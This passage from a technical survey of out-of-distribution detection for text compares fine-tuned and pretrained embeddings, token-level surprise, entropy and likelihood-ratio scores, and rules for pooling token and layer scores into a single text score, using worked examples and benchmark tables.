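| With margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned scores combined | 36.9 | 36.1 | 13.0 |

The margin loss regained more than half of what fine-tuning had lost on background shift, but it did not improve the detection of withheld classes. It seems to have recovered lost information more than it added new information. Techniques designed only to protect the pretrained features produced a similar pattern. When Chen and colleagues trained the classification layer first and then the rest of the network, FPR95 was 60.3% on background shift and 41.6% on withheld classes.

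The recovery was largest for film reviews. With SST-2 as ID data and IMDB as the outliers, the margin loss reduced FPR95 from 91.3% to 32.6%. FPR95 fell only from 88.5% to 72.5% for the toxic comments from Twitter, and did not fall for those from Jigsaw. IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 sentences, so length alone is enough to identify most of them as outliers. This difference in length may also explain why SST-2 accounted for so much of the improvement that Zhou and colleagues reported.

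Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning erases such cues. At several stages of training on SST-2, they measured how accurately a small classifier could use the embeddings to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both accuracies fell during training, as did the AUROC for IMDB reviews. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the explanation well.

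It is less clear how the margin loss recovers the lost ability, because it has no term involving the pretrained embeddings. It may slow their erosion, or it may make what remains of them easier to detect. The second could happen because ID texts from one source share a background, so pulling them together could reduce their spread in directions related to length or style. The Mahalanobis score would then give more weight to any deviation in those directions. Chen and colleagues examined only ordinary fine-tuning in this way, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

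LaCL's results on withheld intents are harder to explain as recovery of a lost ability, because pretrained models are already poor at detecting withheld classes. On CLINC-150, Chen and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 73.3% for the pretrained model and 12.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. If contrastive training improves further on ordinary fine-tuning, it probably adds to the model's ability rather than restoring it. Current evidence suggests that the margin loss mostly recovers sensitivity to a text's source, while contrastive training with altered copies can also improve the detection of new classes. The second conclusion is weaker because it rests mainly on one group's experiments with short requests.

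When the shift is a change of source, keeping the pretrained model is simpler than trying to preserve its features during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' method, GNOME, computes one Mahalanobis score from the pretrained model and one from the fine-tuned model, standardises both on held-out ID texts and averages them. It needs no special training but has to run two models. GNOME had the best average in the test with other tasks, and on each kind of shift it came close to whichever single model did better.

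How well a pretrained model detects out-of-distribution text also depends on the model. FPR95 on background shift was 60.6% with BERT-base and 58.7% with RoBERTa-large, about twice the figure for RoBERTa-base. "Near perfect" therefore fairly describes the results of Uppaal and colleagues, but not pretrained models in general.

### Recent tests

Some recent detectors leave the encoder frozen. *ReMaD* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to large pretrained models without fine-tuning. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off the "fine-tuning paradox". Its detector identifies harmful prompts using three frozen sentence encoders and a model fitted only to safe prompts. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in a collection of offensive tweets, it flagged 2.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best baseline.

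These results do not settle the dispute, for two reasons. First, the safe texts were mostly instructions to AI assistants and the harmful ones came from other collections, so the detector could benefit from a change of source, the kind of shift that frozen models detect best. Second, Ganguly and colleagues avoid fine-tuning for the task but still rely on contrastive training, because developers usually train sentence encoders with contrastive losses on pairs of related texts.

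New topics within a familiar field are still hard to detect. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) tests a Mahalanobis detector on a small language model fine-tuned on 100 medical questions. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution questions, the detector rejected only 24% of questions about anatomy and 35% of those about nutrition. After training on paraphrased questions with an additional loss, the rates were 25% and 35%.

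The harm fine-tuning does to detection may also depend on how many parameters it changes. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters, improved detection in models that connect images with text and did not damage their pretrained features.

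## Scores for single tokens

The training methods described so far are meant to improve one score for the whole text. A detector can use this score to reject a text but not to identify which word is the problem, and a single garbled word may hardly change the score. A token score measures how unusual one token is in its context.

### Surprise, entropy and distance

Token scores measure three different things. The surprise of a token is its negative log-probability given the preceding tokens:

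$$u_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The length-normalised log-perplexity is the average of these values. The entropy of the next-token distribution has the same formula as a classifier's entropy, with the vocabulary in place of the labels. It depends on how many continuations were plausible, not on which token comes next. If the model's probabilities are right, it equals the expected surprise of the next token.

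The third kind of score ignores next-token probabilities. It takes the token's embedding $e_t$ and measures the distance to the closest embedding in a collection $M$ of tokens from normal texts:

$$d_t = \min_{m \in M} \lVert e_t - m \rVert$$

With an encoder such as BERT, the embedding reflects the words on both sides of the token.

Suppose a bank's customer writes "Cancel my card as soon as yellow". The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

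| Token | Its probability | Other possible tokens | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 0.01 | 990 at 0.001 each | 4.61 | 6.88 |
| my | 0.5 | 50 at 0.01 each | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| card | 0.4 | 600 at 0.001 each | 0.92 | 4.51 |
| as | 0.05 | 95 at 0.01 each | 3.00 | 4.52 |
| soon | 0.9 | 10 at 0.01 each | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| as | 0.99 | 10 at 0.001 each | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| yellow | 0.0001 | "possible" at 0.98, 199 at 0.0001 each | 9.21 | 0.20 |

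At the last position, the model gave "possible" nearly all the probability, so the entropy is only 0.20, but the word that appeared, "yellow", has a surprise of 9.21. Hundreds of words could follow "Cancel my", so the entropy there is 4.51, but "card" was the most likely and its surprise is only 0.92. A detector that used only entropy would flag the normal opening word "Cancel" and accept "yellow".

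Subtracting entropy from surprise shows whether a token was less likely than the model's uncertainty would suggest. The difference is 9.0 for "yellow" and negative for every other token. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, use the card game bridge to show why some such correction is needed. There are about 635 billion possible hands, all equally likely, so every hand has a surprise of 27.2. The entropy is also 27.2, so no hand stands out. Graliński and colleagues propose their own measure of strangeness and report that it finds grammatical errors better than low probability does when no labelled errors are available.

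*X-WAD* (2026) still uses plain surprise, mapping it token by token over web requests to detect attacks and to find mislabelled or tampered examples in training data.

### A surname, a recipe and a misspelling

A rare but legitimate surname, as in "Dear Mr Cholmondeley", has high surprise because the model gives rare names low probability. Thousands of names could follow "Mr", so the entropy there is also high, and subtracting it from the surprise removes part of the false alarm. Embedding distance should work best here, because the context marks the word as a surname and its embedding probably lies near those of other surnames.

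Scores for single tokens may miss a fluent recipe sent to a news summariser. A general language model can easily predict the words of "add two cups of flour", so they get low surprise scores, although a model trained only on news would probably give them higher ones. Embedding distance may flag "flour" if the normal texts are all news, but perhaps not "add" or "two". Highlighting single words would not explain much anyway, because each word is fine and only the text as a whole is out of place.

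A misspelling such as "recieve" usually has high surprise. The entropy at that position cannot react to it, because it depends only on the preceding words. Embedding distance may miss it too. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, found that BERT's embeddings tend to smooth out errors of form, because pretraining favours meaning over spelling. (This is why Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *DiFA*, score a word's form and its meaning separately.)

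### Subtracting a background model

As the surname shows, a token can be improbable because it doesn't fit the ID texts or because it is rare everywhere, so low likelihood alone doesn't make it OOD. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem with DNA. They trained a generative model on sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered later. Likelihood reached an AUROC of only 62.6%, because it depended heavily on the share of G and C in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

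The effect was worse in images. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, which resulted in an AUROC of 8.9%. The digits have more empty background, and the share of background pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85.

Ren and colleagues therefore compare the ID model $p$ with a background model $p_0$, which should capture only such general statistics. With the sign chosen so that higher means more unusual, their score is

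$$s_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log \frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Each term is the token's surprise under the ID model minus its surprise under the background model. The argument for the ratio assumes that an input consists of independent background and semantic parts, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. If both models describe the background equally well, $p(x_B)$ and $p_0(x_B)$ cancel and only the semantic part remains.

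The background model has the same architecture as the ID model, but it is trained on ID sequences with typically 10% to 20% of the letters randomly replaced. The replacements destroy specific patterns but preserve overall proportions. Together with a penalty on large network weights, this raised AUROC to 75.5% for the bacteria and 99.4% for the digits. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using different outliers from those in the test.

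Suppose the background model gives "yellow" in the example message a probability of 0.001, because it has not learned what normally follows "as soon as". The token's score is then $\ln(0.001/0.0001) = 2.3$. If both models give a rare surname a probability of 0.00001, its score is zero. Surprise alone would rank the surname (11.5) above "yellow" (9.2), while the ratio correctly ranks "yellow" higher.

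Ren and colleagues mention text only as a possible application, where common function words would be the background. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) were the first to test the ratio on text, in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*. They trained small recurrent language models on requests to digital assistants. For the background model, they replaced each word, with probability 0.5, by one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to its square root.

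One test used ROSTD, a collection of about 4,600 outliers that people wrote for the purpose. The other used the SNIPS dataset, with some intents withheld entirely and the remaining ones covering 75% of the training data. The table shows AUROC.

| Score | ROSTD, written outliers | SNIPS, withheld intents |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Ratio, uniform noise | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Ratio, noise by frequency | 93.6% | 94.0% |
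| Ratio, noise by square root of frequency | 96.4% | 92.7% |

The ratio helped a lot with withheld intents, where outliers and normal requests share most of their wording. With the written outliers, likelihood alone already worked well, and two of the three ratios lowered AUROC. Gangal and colleagues nonetheless write that the ratio always outperforms likelihood. Their claim better fits their other model, which learns a probability $p(x \mid y)$ for each intent $y$ and adds up $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ over the intents. With the best noise for each dataset, the ratio raised that model's AUROC from 97.4% to 98.2% on ROSTD and from 85.2% to 95.8% on SNIPS.

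The type of noise matters because it determines which words the background model treats as common. If half the words are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 10,000, every word has a probability of at least 0.00005 at each position. That is five times the probability the ID model gave the surname, so the surname's score rises from zero to 1.6 and the surname looks unusual again. Noise that follows word frequency avoids this problem, but it was the worst choice on ROSTD, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

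The ratio should be better suited to detecting semantic shift than background shift. If a new website's reviews differ only in style, both models may assign that style equally low probability, so its effect cancels in the ratio.

The formula gives a value for every token, but Gangal and colleagues used only the sum, to judge whole texts. Later work uses a pretrained language model as the background model for a fine-tuned version of the same model.

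### Training a model whose surprise separates texts better

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, keep average surprise as the score but change the model that computes it. They see problems with both obvious choices. A pretrained model fine-tuned on ID text may give outliers low surprise because its pretraining data included similar texts, as with the recipe. A model trained from scratch on ID text has not been trained on such texts, but it learns a less compact representation of the ID data, and some outliers may fall inside it.

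Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. In this case the teacher is GPT-2 small, an early pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on ID text. The student starts from random weights and reads only ID text. For a text of $T$ tokens, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) + (1 - \lambda) \sum_{l} \mathcal{L}_l$$

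The first term, the KL term, makes the student match the teacher's whole next-token distribution. After "Cancel my", for example, the student learns that "order" and "subscription" are also plausible, even if the training text continues with "card". The paper prints a minus sign before this term, which would push the student away from the teacher.

The method is called multi-level because of its second term. For each token and each student layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}_l$ compares the student's internal vector with the teacher's vectors for the same token from several layers, then pulls the student's vector towards the most similar ones, after a learned linear transformation. This should give the student the structure that the teacher gained from pretraining, without training the student on how the teacher processes recipes.

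The table compares the AUROC of average surprise from the three models. The last row averages the results for six groups of newsgroup topics.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | From scratch | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC-150 requests | 89.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| SST film reviews | 92.7% | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| ROSTD requests | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 76.6% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model comes from training from scratch. Distillation adds up to two more percentage points. Its clearest benefit was on film reviews, where it reduced the false alarm rate from 18.0% to 9.5% when 95% of outliers were caught.

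Pretraining made surprise a worse score here, but Uppaal and colleagues found that embedding distances from a pretrained encoder detected changes of source almost perfectly without fine-tuning. These findings are compatible because pretraining on varied text helps a model place different sources in different regions of embedding space and also makes all of them easier to predict.

On ROSTD, the choice of model also mattered more than the likelihood ratio. The best ratio based on the plain recurrent model reached 96.4%, while the transformer trained from scratch reached 99.1% without a background model. Wu and colleagues note that the two methods could be combined. They too judge whole texts, since they evaluate only the average over tokens.

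### Comparing next-token distributions

Systems that translate or summarise also produce next-token distributions as they write. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) uses these distributions to detect unfamiliar input. The method doesn't need the system's embeddings, so it could work with a model behind an online service if the service returns the full distributions.

They compare distributions mainly with the Rényi divergence:

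$$D_\alpha(p \,\Vert\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_{v} p_v^{\alpha}\, q_v^{1 - \alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Smaller values of $\alpha$ give more weight to unlikely tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, the outputs (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03, 0, 0) have almost the same KL divergence from the uniform distribution, 1.22 and 1.25. Their Rényi divergences with $\alpha = 0.5$ differ more, at 0.88 and 1.09. In the experiments on dialogue, detection improved with small values of $\alpha$, so the unlikely tokens seem to carry useful information about the input.

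The first version of Rainproof measures the divergence of each output distribution from the uniform distribution and averages these divergences over the output. The direction of this score is confusing because Darrin and colleagues flag large values, which occur when the model is confident, but also describe the score as the model's average uncertainty. Flagging confidence can make sense, since a failing translation model may confidently copy its input. In one of their examples, a model translating from Spanish returned a Catalan sentence unchanged. The sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

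The second version replaces the uniform distribution with references from normal use. It averages the output distributions for a text into one distribution $\bar{p}(x)$, does the same for a set $R$ of ID texts, and takes the divergence from the closest reference:

$$s(x) = \min_{r \in R} D_\alpha\big(\bar{p}(r) \,\Vert\, \bar{p}(x)\big)$$

Using more than about 1,200 reference texts hardly improved the results. Both versions evaluate whole texts, and the second can also show the user which reference text was closest.

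For the translation models, the out-of-distribution text was in a closely related language, such as Afrikaans instead of Dutch, or from another domain, such as medicine. For the dialogue system, it was other kinds of conversation. The table shows AUROC. The surprise, maximum-softmax and Mahalanobis scores are baselines.

| Score | Related language | New domain | Other dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
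| Average surprise of the output | 78% | 73% | 65% |
| Maximum softmax, averaged | 87% | 79% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 78% | 84% |
| Rainproof, uniform | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| Rainproof, references | 88% | 86% | 86% |

The uniform version was best for changes of language, and the references helped most with dialogue. Results were much weaker with BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model whose developers had not specifically trained it on German. Darrin and colleagues used BLOOMZ to translate into English and tried to separate German input from input in languages the model had learned. The uniform version reached 58%, the Mahalanobis distance 66% and the version with references 71%.

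Better detection did not always lead to better translations. Darrin and colleagues set thresholds that rejected about a fifth of the ID texts and measured BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. Across all accepted texts, BLEU rose from 48.1 to 54.8 with the uniform version, to 51.0 with references, and to 55.3 with average surprise, the weakest detector in the table.

They nonetheless warn that filtering by likelihood tends to remove OOD texts that the model translates well. The evidence for this is mixed. On one quality measure, likelihood's correlation with quality was 0.25 for ID texts and −0.23 for OOD texts, but on the other two measures it was positive for both.

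### Finding the odd words

Two recent methods locate odd words and also score whole texts. TokenCore, by Cao and colleagues, stores the BERT embedding of every word in the normal training texts. It then uses the distance $d_t$ from a new word's embedding to the closest stored one as the word's score. If BERT's tokeniser splits a word into pieces, TokenCore takes the largest value in each dimension across the pieces' embeddings. Comparing a text of 50 words with 100,000 stored embeddings takes five million distance calculations, though approximate search can reduce this.

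Cao and colleagues marked the odd words in three datasets: text messages with inserted gibberish, restaurant reviews where the normal texts are positive and the odd words express strong criticism, and sentences with grammatical errors. TokenCore's AUROC for words was 67.9% on the text messages, 82.7% on the reviews and 63.7% on the grammatical errors. Its average of 71.5% was only slightly above the 70.1% of LUNAR, a general detector that also uses nearest neighbours. On the text messages, a simple statistical method called ECOD did much better than TokenCore, with 81.9%. TokenCore's average AUROC for whole texts was 73.4%.

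*SIM* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of this design. One is that a distance over the whole embedding can hide an anomaly that affects only a few dimensions. Suppose each of BERT's 768 dimensions normally adds 0.01 to the squared distance, for a total of 7.68. If a misspelling adds another 0.09 in each of 12 dimensions, the total rises by only 14%, to 8.76, even though the sum over those 12 dimensions rises tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.20. SIM therefore splits the embedding into equal blocks, uses attention to relate the blocks to each other, and computes the token's score with a small network.

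The other weakness is that embeddings of misspelt or ungrammatical words lie close to normal ones. Yan and colleagues create artificial anomalies with the same property. They take normal token embeddings, push each one away from its nearest neighbours, and then rescale it so that its distance from the centre of the batch stays the same. With $y = 1$ for artificial anomalies and $y = 0$ for normal tokens, the loss for a token with score $s$ is

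$$(1 - y)\,|s'| + y \max(0,\; a - s'), \qquad s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This loss pulls normal scores towards the centre $\mu$ and pushes anomalies at least $a$ standard deviations above it. With $a = 3$, a normal token at $s' = 0.5$ has a loss of 0.5 and an anomaly at $s' = 2$ has a loss of 1. Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from 5,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, not from real scores, $s'$ is nearly the same as $s$. The idea resembles the off-manifold examples of Kong and colleagues, but applies to single tokens.

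The table shows AUROC and AUPR for words, in percent. Yan and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so TokenCore's results differ slightly from the original ones.

| Method | Gibberish | Criticism in reviews | Grammatical errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOD | 82.6 / 2.9 | 69.5 / 7.3 | 47.2 / 2.6 | 66.4 / 4.3 |
| TokenCore | 70.3 / 1.4 | 81.9 / 4.8 | 64.0 / 3.8 | 72.1 / 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.2 / 38.8 | 47.5 / 7.4 | 42.4 / 2.8 | 60.7 / 16.3 |
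| SIM | 98.4 / 28.7 | 74.8 / 17.8 | 72.1 / 5.2 | 81.8 / 17.3 |

SIM was much better than TokenCore at detecting gibberish and somewhat better on grammar, but its AUROC on reviews was seven points lower. For whole texts, SIM's average AUROC was 84.8% and TokenCore's was 73.6%. The difference is partly because SIM uses the highest token score in a text, while TokenCore uses the average. GPT-4.1-nano is a small, dated language model, so its results are not evidence about current models.

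The low AUPR figures are a more serious problem for highlighting odd words. Such words are often less than 1% of the total, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. SIM's AUPR on grammatical errors was only 5.2%. The datasets are also small, with 50 critical reviews and 30 ungrammatical sentences.

SIM's advantage also depends on all its parts. On gibberish, replacing the attention between blocks, the artificial anomalies or the loss with a simpler alternative lowered its AUROC for words from 98.4% to between 49% and 61%, below TokenCore's 70.3%. The best size for the artificial shift was small for gibberish and larger for reviews and grammar, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of odd word to expect would find it hard to choose one.

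## Pooling token information into a sequence score

A detector that scores tokens still needs one number to accept or reject the whole text. Pooling reduces the token values to this number, as SIM does with the maximum and TokenCore with the average.

### Pooling scores and pooling embeddings

A detector can score each token and pool the scores, or it can pool the token embeddings into one vector and score that vector. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a text has two tokens whose embeddings are each 3 units from the centre of the normal data, in opposite directions. Averaging their distances gives a score of 3, but averaging the embeddings first gives a vector at the centre, which has a score of 0.

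For token scores $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the common pooling rules are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_t a_t, \qquad \text{top-}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \,\in\, k \text{ highest}} a_t$$

$$\text{log-sum-exp} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\beta a_t}\Big), \qquad \text{attention} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{r_s}}\, a_t$$

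Log-sum-exp approaches the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero and the maximum as $\beta$ grows. Some definitions omit the factor $1/T$, which adds $(\log T)/\beta$ to the score and makes longer texts look more unusual. Attention pooling is a weighted average in which $r_t$ is the relevance of token $t$. The relevance can come from a trained network or from the token scores, for example $r_t = \beta a_t$.

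The table applies these rules to the surprise values of two invented messages, "Cancel my card as soon as yellow" and "Cancel my card as soon as possible".

| Rule | Ending in "possible" | Ending in "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.34 | 2.65 |
| Top-2 | 3.80 | 6.91 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 1$ | 2.90 | 7.28 |
| Attention, $r_t = a_t$ | 4.11 | 9.15 |
| Maximum | 4.61 | 9.21 |

A detector's score also depends on whether it averages token probabilities or their logarithms. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 have a mean probability of 0.68, which looks normal. Averaging their logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.09. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the mean token probability can be overconfident. Other rules weight tokens unequally. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, which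 weights each token's surprise by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is left out.

*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) lists several rules for pooling embedding vectors: the average, the sum, the maximum in each dimension, and the embedding of one designated token, such as the last. The maximum can produce a vector that belongs to no token. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) become (3, 3). Attention pooling compares each embedding with a vector called the query and gives more weight to the embeddings that match it.

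Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, asks which pooled vector lies closest to the embeddings that matter for a task. The average is best when every embedding matters. The maximum is best only when a single embedding matters and has the highest value in every dimension. Attention can come close to the best weights in either case if the relevant embeddings get clearly higher relevance scores than the rest. With one relevant token among 100, a score lead of 5 gives that token 60% of the weight, and a lead of 10 gives it over 99%. Brothers tested this on reinforcement learning and images, not on OOD text.

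### One odd token or many slightly odd ones

A simple model shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with independent, normally distributed scores. In ID texts, each score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one kind of OOD text, a single token's score is higher by 5. In another, every token's score is higher by 0.5. The AUROC of each rule is approximately:

| Rule | One token shifted by 5 | Every token shifted by 0.5 |
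|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Top-5 | 96% | 93% |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 1$ | 97% | over 99% |
| Maximum | 99% | 80% |

The mean of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, and shifting one token by 5 raises the mean by 0.05. The difference between the mean of an OOD text and that of an ID text therefore averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2} = 0.141$. The OOD text has the higher mean with probability $\Phi(0.05/0.141) = 64\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every token shifts by 0.5 instead, the mean rises by 0.5 and the probability is $\Phi(3.5)$, or over 99.9%.

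The highest of 100 standard normal token scores is about 2.5 on average, so a token with a score near 5 usually stands out. But if every score rises by 0.5, the maximum also rises by only 0.5. The maximum has a standard deviation of 0.43 between texts, so much of this shift is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The best rule therefore depends on how the oddity is spread across the text. The maximum suits a garbled word in an otherwise normal message, and the mean suits a text whose style makes every word slightly less likely. Log-sum-exp is a good compromise in this model, but $\beta = 1$ works well partly because the scores have a standard deviation of 1. The developer would have to adjust $\beta$ for scores on another scale.

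Real data show a similar dependence. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which a small language model answers easy requests and passes hard ones to a larger model, based on the small model's pooled token probabilities. In one translation, nearly all tokens were highly predictable and a few were very uncertain, but summing over all tokens largely hid the uncertain ones. Pooling by a quantile of the token scores, such as the score of the least certain token or a less extreme one, could work better than the sum or mean, but no single quantile worked best on every dataset. A rule trained on many quantiles was the most consistent. A detector trained only on ID texts cannot learn such a rule in the same way, because it has no outliers to compare them with.

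### Dependence between tokens and text length

Token scores in real text are not independent. For example, an author's unusual but legitimate style may make many words more surprising at once. Suppose a text has 100 token scores, each with variance 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of their mean is then $(1 + 99 \times 0.1)/100 = 0.109$ instead of 0.01, as if the text had only about nine independent tokens.

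This lowers the mean's AUROC for the small shift in every token from over 99.9% to 86%, and no amount of extra text would raise it above 87%. For the same shift, the maximum's AUROC falls from 80% to roughly 75%. The maximum still detects the single odd token about 99% of the time, because correlation between the normal tokens hardly affects how far that token stands out.

As a text gets longer, the mean token score becomes worse at detecting a single odd token but better at detecting a small shift in every token. With independent tokens, the AUROC for detecting one token shifted by 5 is 87% in a 10-token text, 64% with 100 tokens and 54% with 1,000. If every token shifts by 0.5 instead, the AUROC rises from 87% with 10 tokens to above 99.9% with 100.

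A detector also has to compare texts of different lengths. The highest of 10 normal scores averages 1.5, while the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2, so a fixed threshold on the maximum flags too many long texts. The mean has the same expected value at every length in this model, but it varies more in short texts, so they cause most of its false alarms. Separate thresholds for different lengths would reduce both problems.

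In text that a language model generates, average surprise can change with length. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that, after the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every further 10 tokens. Longer outputs can therefore have lower average surprise without being more familiar. Gupta and colleagues report that summing led the small model to hand off long answers too often, while averaging could have the opposite effect. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also treats dividing by length as only a partial fix.

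However, removing the effect of length can discard useful information. In *TokUR* (2025), which detects faulty solutions to maths problems, dividing by length lowered the AUROC of two scores, and length alone was a competitive signal. An OOD detector could also benefit from length when outliers are much longer than ID texts, as IMDB reviews are compared with SST-2 sentences. Length would not help it detect outliers of ordinary length.

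### When averaging embeddings helps

BERT and similar encoders place a special marker before each text, and a classifier usually computes the label from that marker's last-layer embedding. Many detectors use the same classification embedding. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead average the embeddings $h_{l,t}$ of all $T$ tokens in all $L$ layers:

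$$z = \frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t}$$

They call this method Avg-Avg. They tested it with RoBERTa-base on the four ID datasets that Zhou and colleagues used, taking outliers from other tasks. All rows in the table use the Mahalanobis distance, and the values are averages over the four datasets.

| Embedding | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification embedding, last layer | 96.7% | 17.4% |
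| Average of tokens, last layer | 97.0% | 14.8% |
| Classification embedding, average of layers | 97.4% | 13.3% |
| Average of tokens and layers (Avg-Avg) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Classification embedding after margin-loss training | 97.8% | 12.5% |

Each kind of averaging helped a little, and the combination helped far more than either alone. The combination needs no special training, yet it also did better than the margin loss. Choosing the layers carefully would have added little. In one test, Chen, Bi and colleagues searched for the best subset of layers on the test data, and its AUROC was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of all layers together.

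The improvement was mostly in detecting background shift. With SST-2 as ID data, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% on IMDB reviews and from 75.5% to 82.3% on customer reviews. It rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% for withheld news categories, and from 97.6% to 97.9% for requests outside a known set of intents. Length again seems to affect the results, since a small classifier could predict a sentence's length group with 91.3% accuracy from the Avg-Avg embedding, but only 48.6% from the classification embedding.

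Hofmann and colleagues construct a toy case in which averaging token embeddings fails. Every text has two tokens with two-dimensional embeddings. In ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is close to (0, 0) in both cases, so no score computed from it can separate ID from OOD texts.

These findings are compatible because they compare averaging with different alternatives. Avg-Avg replaces a single embedding, which fine-tuning has optimised for the labels, with an average that retains much of the information the single embedding has lost. The toy case compares the average with the full set of token embeddings, which always contains at least as much information as the average.

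Whether averaging preserves a shift also depends on the shift's direction. A change of source probably moves many token embeddings in a similar direction, so averaging keeps the shift while reducing random variation. In the toy case, the OOD tokens differ from the ID tokens by (−2, 0) and (2, 0), which cancel exactly. Exact cancellation should be rare in real text, but partial cancellation may be common.

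### Combining scores from different layers

The same choice between pooling embeddings and pooling scores applies when combining layers. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) pool scores in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. They found that the last layer is rarely the best for detection and that performance across layers varies greatly with the task.

Their method computes an ordinary score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, for each layer and class, so a 12-layer encoder gives 12 scores per class. A general anomaly detector then compares these 12 scores jointly with those of the training texts from that class. The final score is the lowest result over all classes, since an ID text should look normal for at least one of them. The cosine score does not use classes, so it skips this step. The procedure needs no outliers.

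The 2023 preprint of this work compares several ways to combine the layers on more than 180 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in four languages. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits of the data isolate a point. The rank-weighted depth measures how close a point lies to the edge of the training data along many random directions. The table shows average AUROC.

| Score in each layer | Last layer only | Mean of layer scores | Isolation forest | Rank-weighted depth |
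|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% |
| Cosine | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% |

Taking the mean over layers made the Mahalanobis score much worse, probably because the score's typical size differs between layers. If one layer's distances normally vary by 100 and another's by 1, an unusual value in the second layer barely changes the mean. A detector trained on normal combinations of scores can account for these differences.

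The 99% for cosine with rank-weighted depth is the best result from many combinations on the same benchmark, and the same depth measure made the Mahalanobis score worse. The isolation forest is a safer choice because it improved every underlying score. According to the preprint, the method outperforms the best single layer, chosen with knowledge of the test outliers, but according to the published abstract, the results are only comparable.

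These experiments also cast some doubt on how widely Avg-Avg's gain applies. One baseline combined the layers' embeddings with power means, a generalisation of the average, before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was 80%, compared with 92% for the last layer alone. Part of the difference may come from estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class, since the benchmark's tasks have up to 77 classes and such estimates can be poor when there are few texts per class.

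### How AP-OOD learns where to look

AP-OOD, the method by Hofmann and colleagues, replaces the plain average in the Mahalanobis distance with attention pooling. It starts by writing the distance as a sum over directions:

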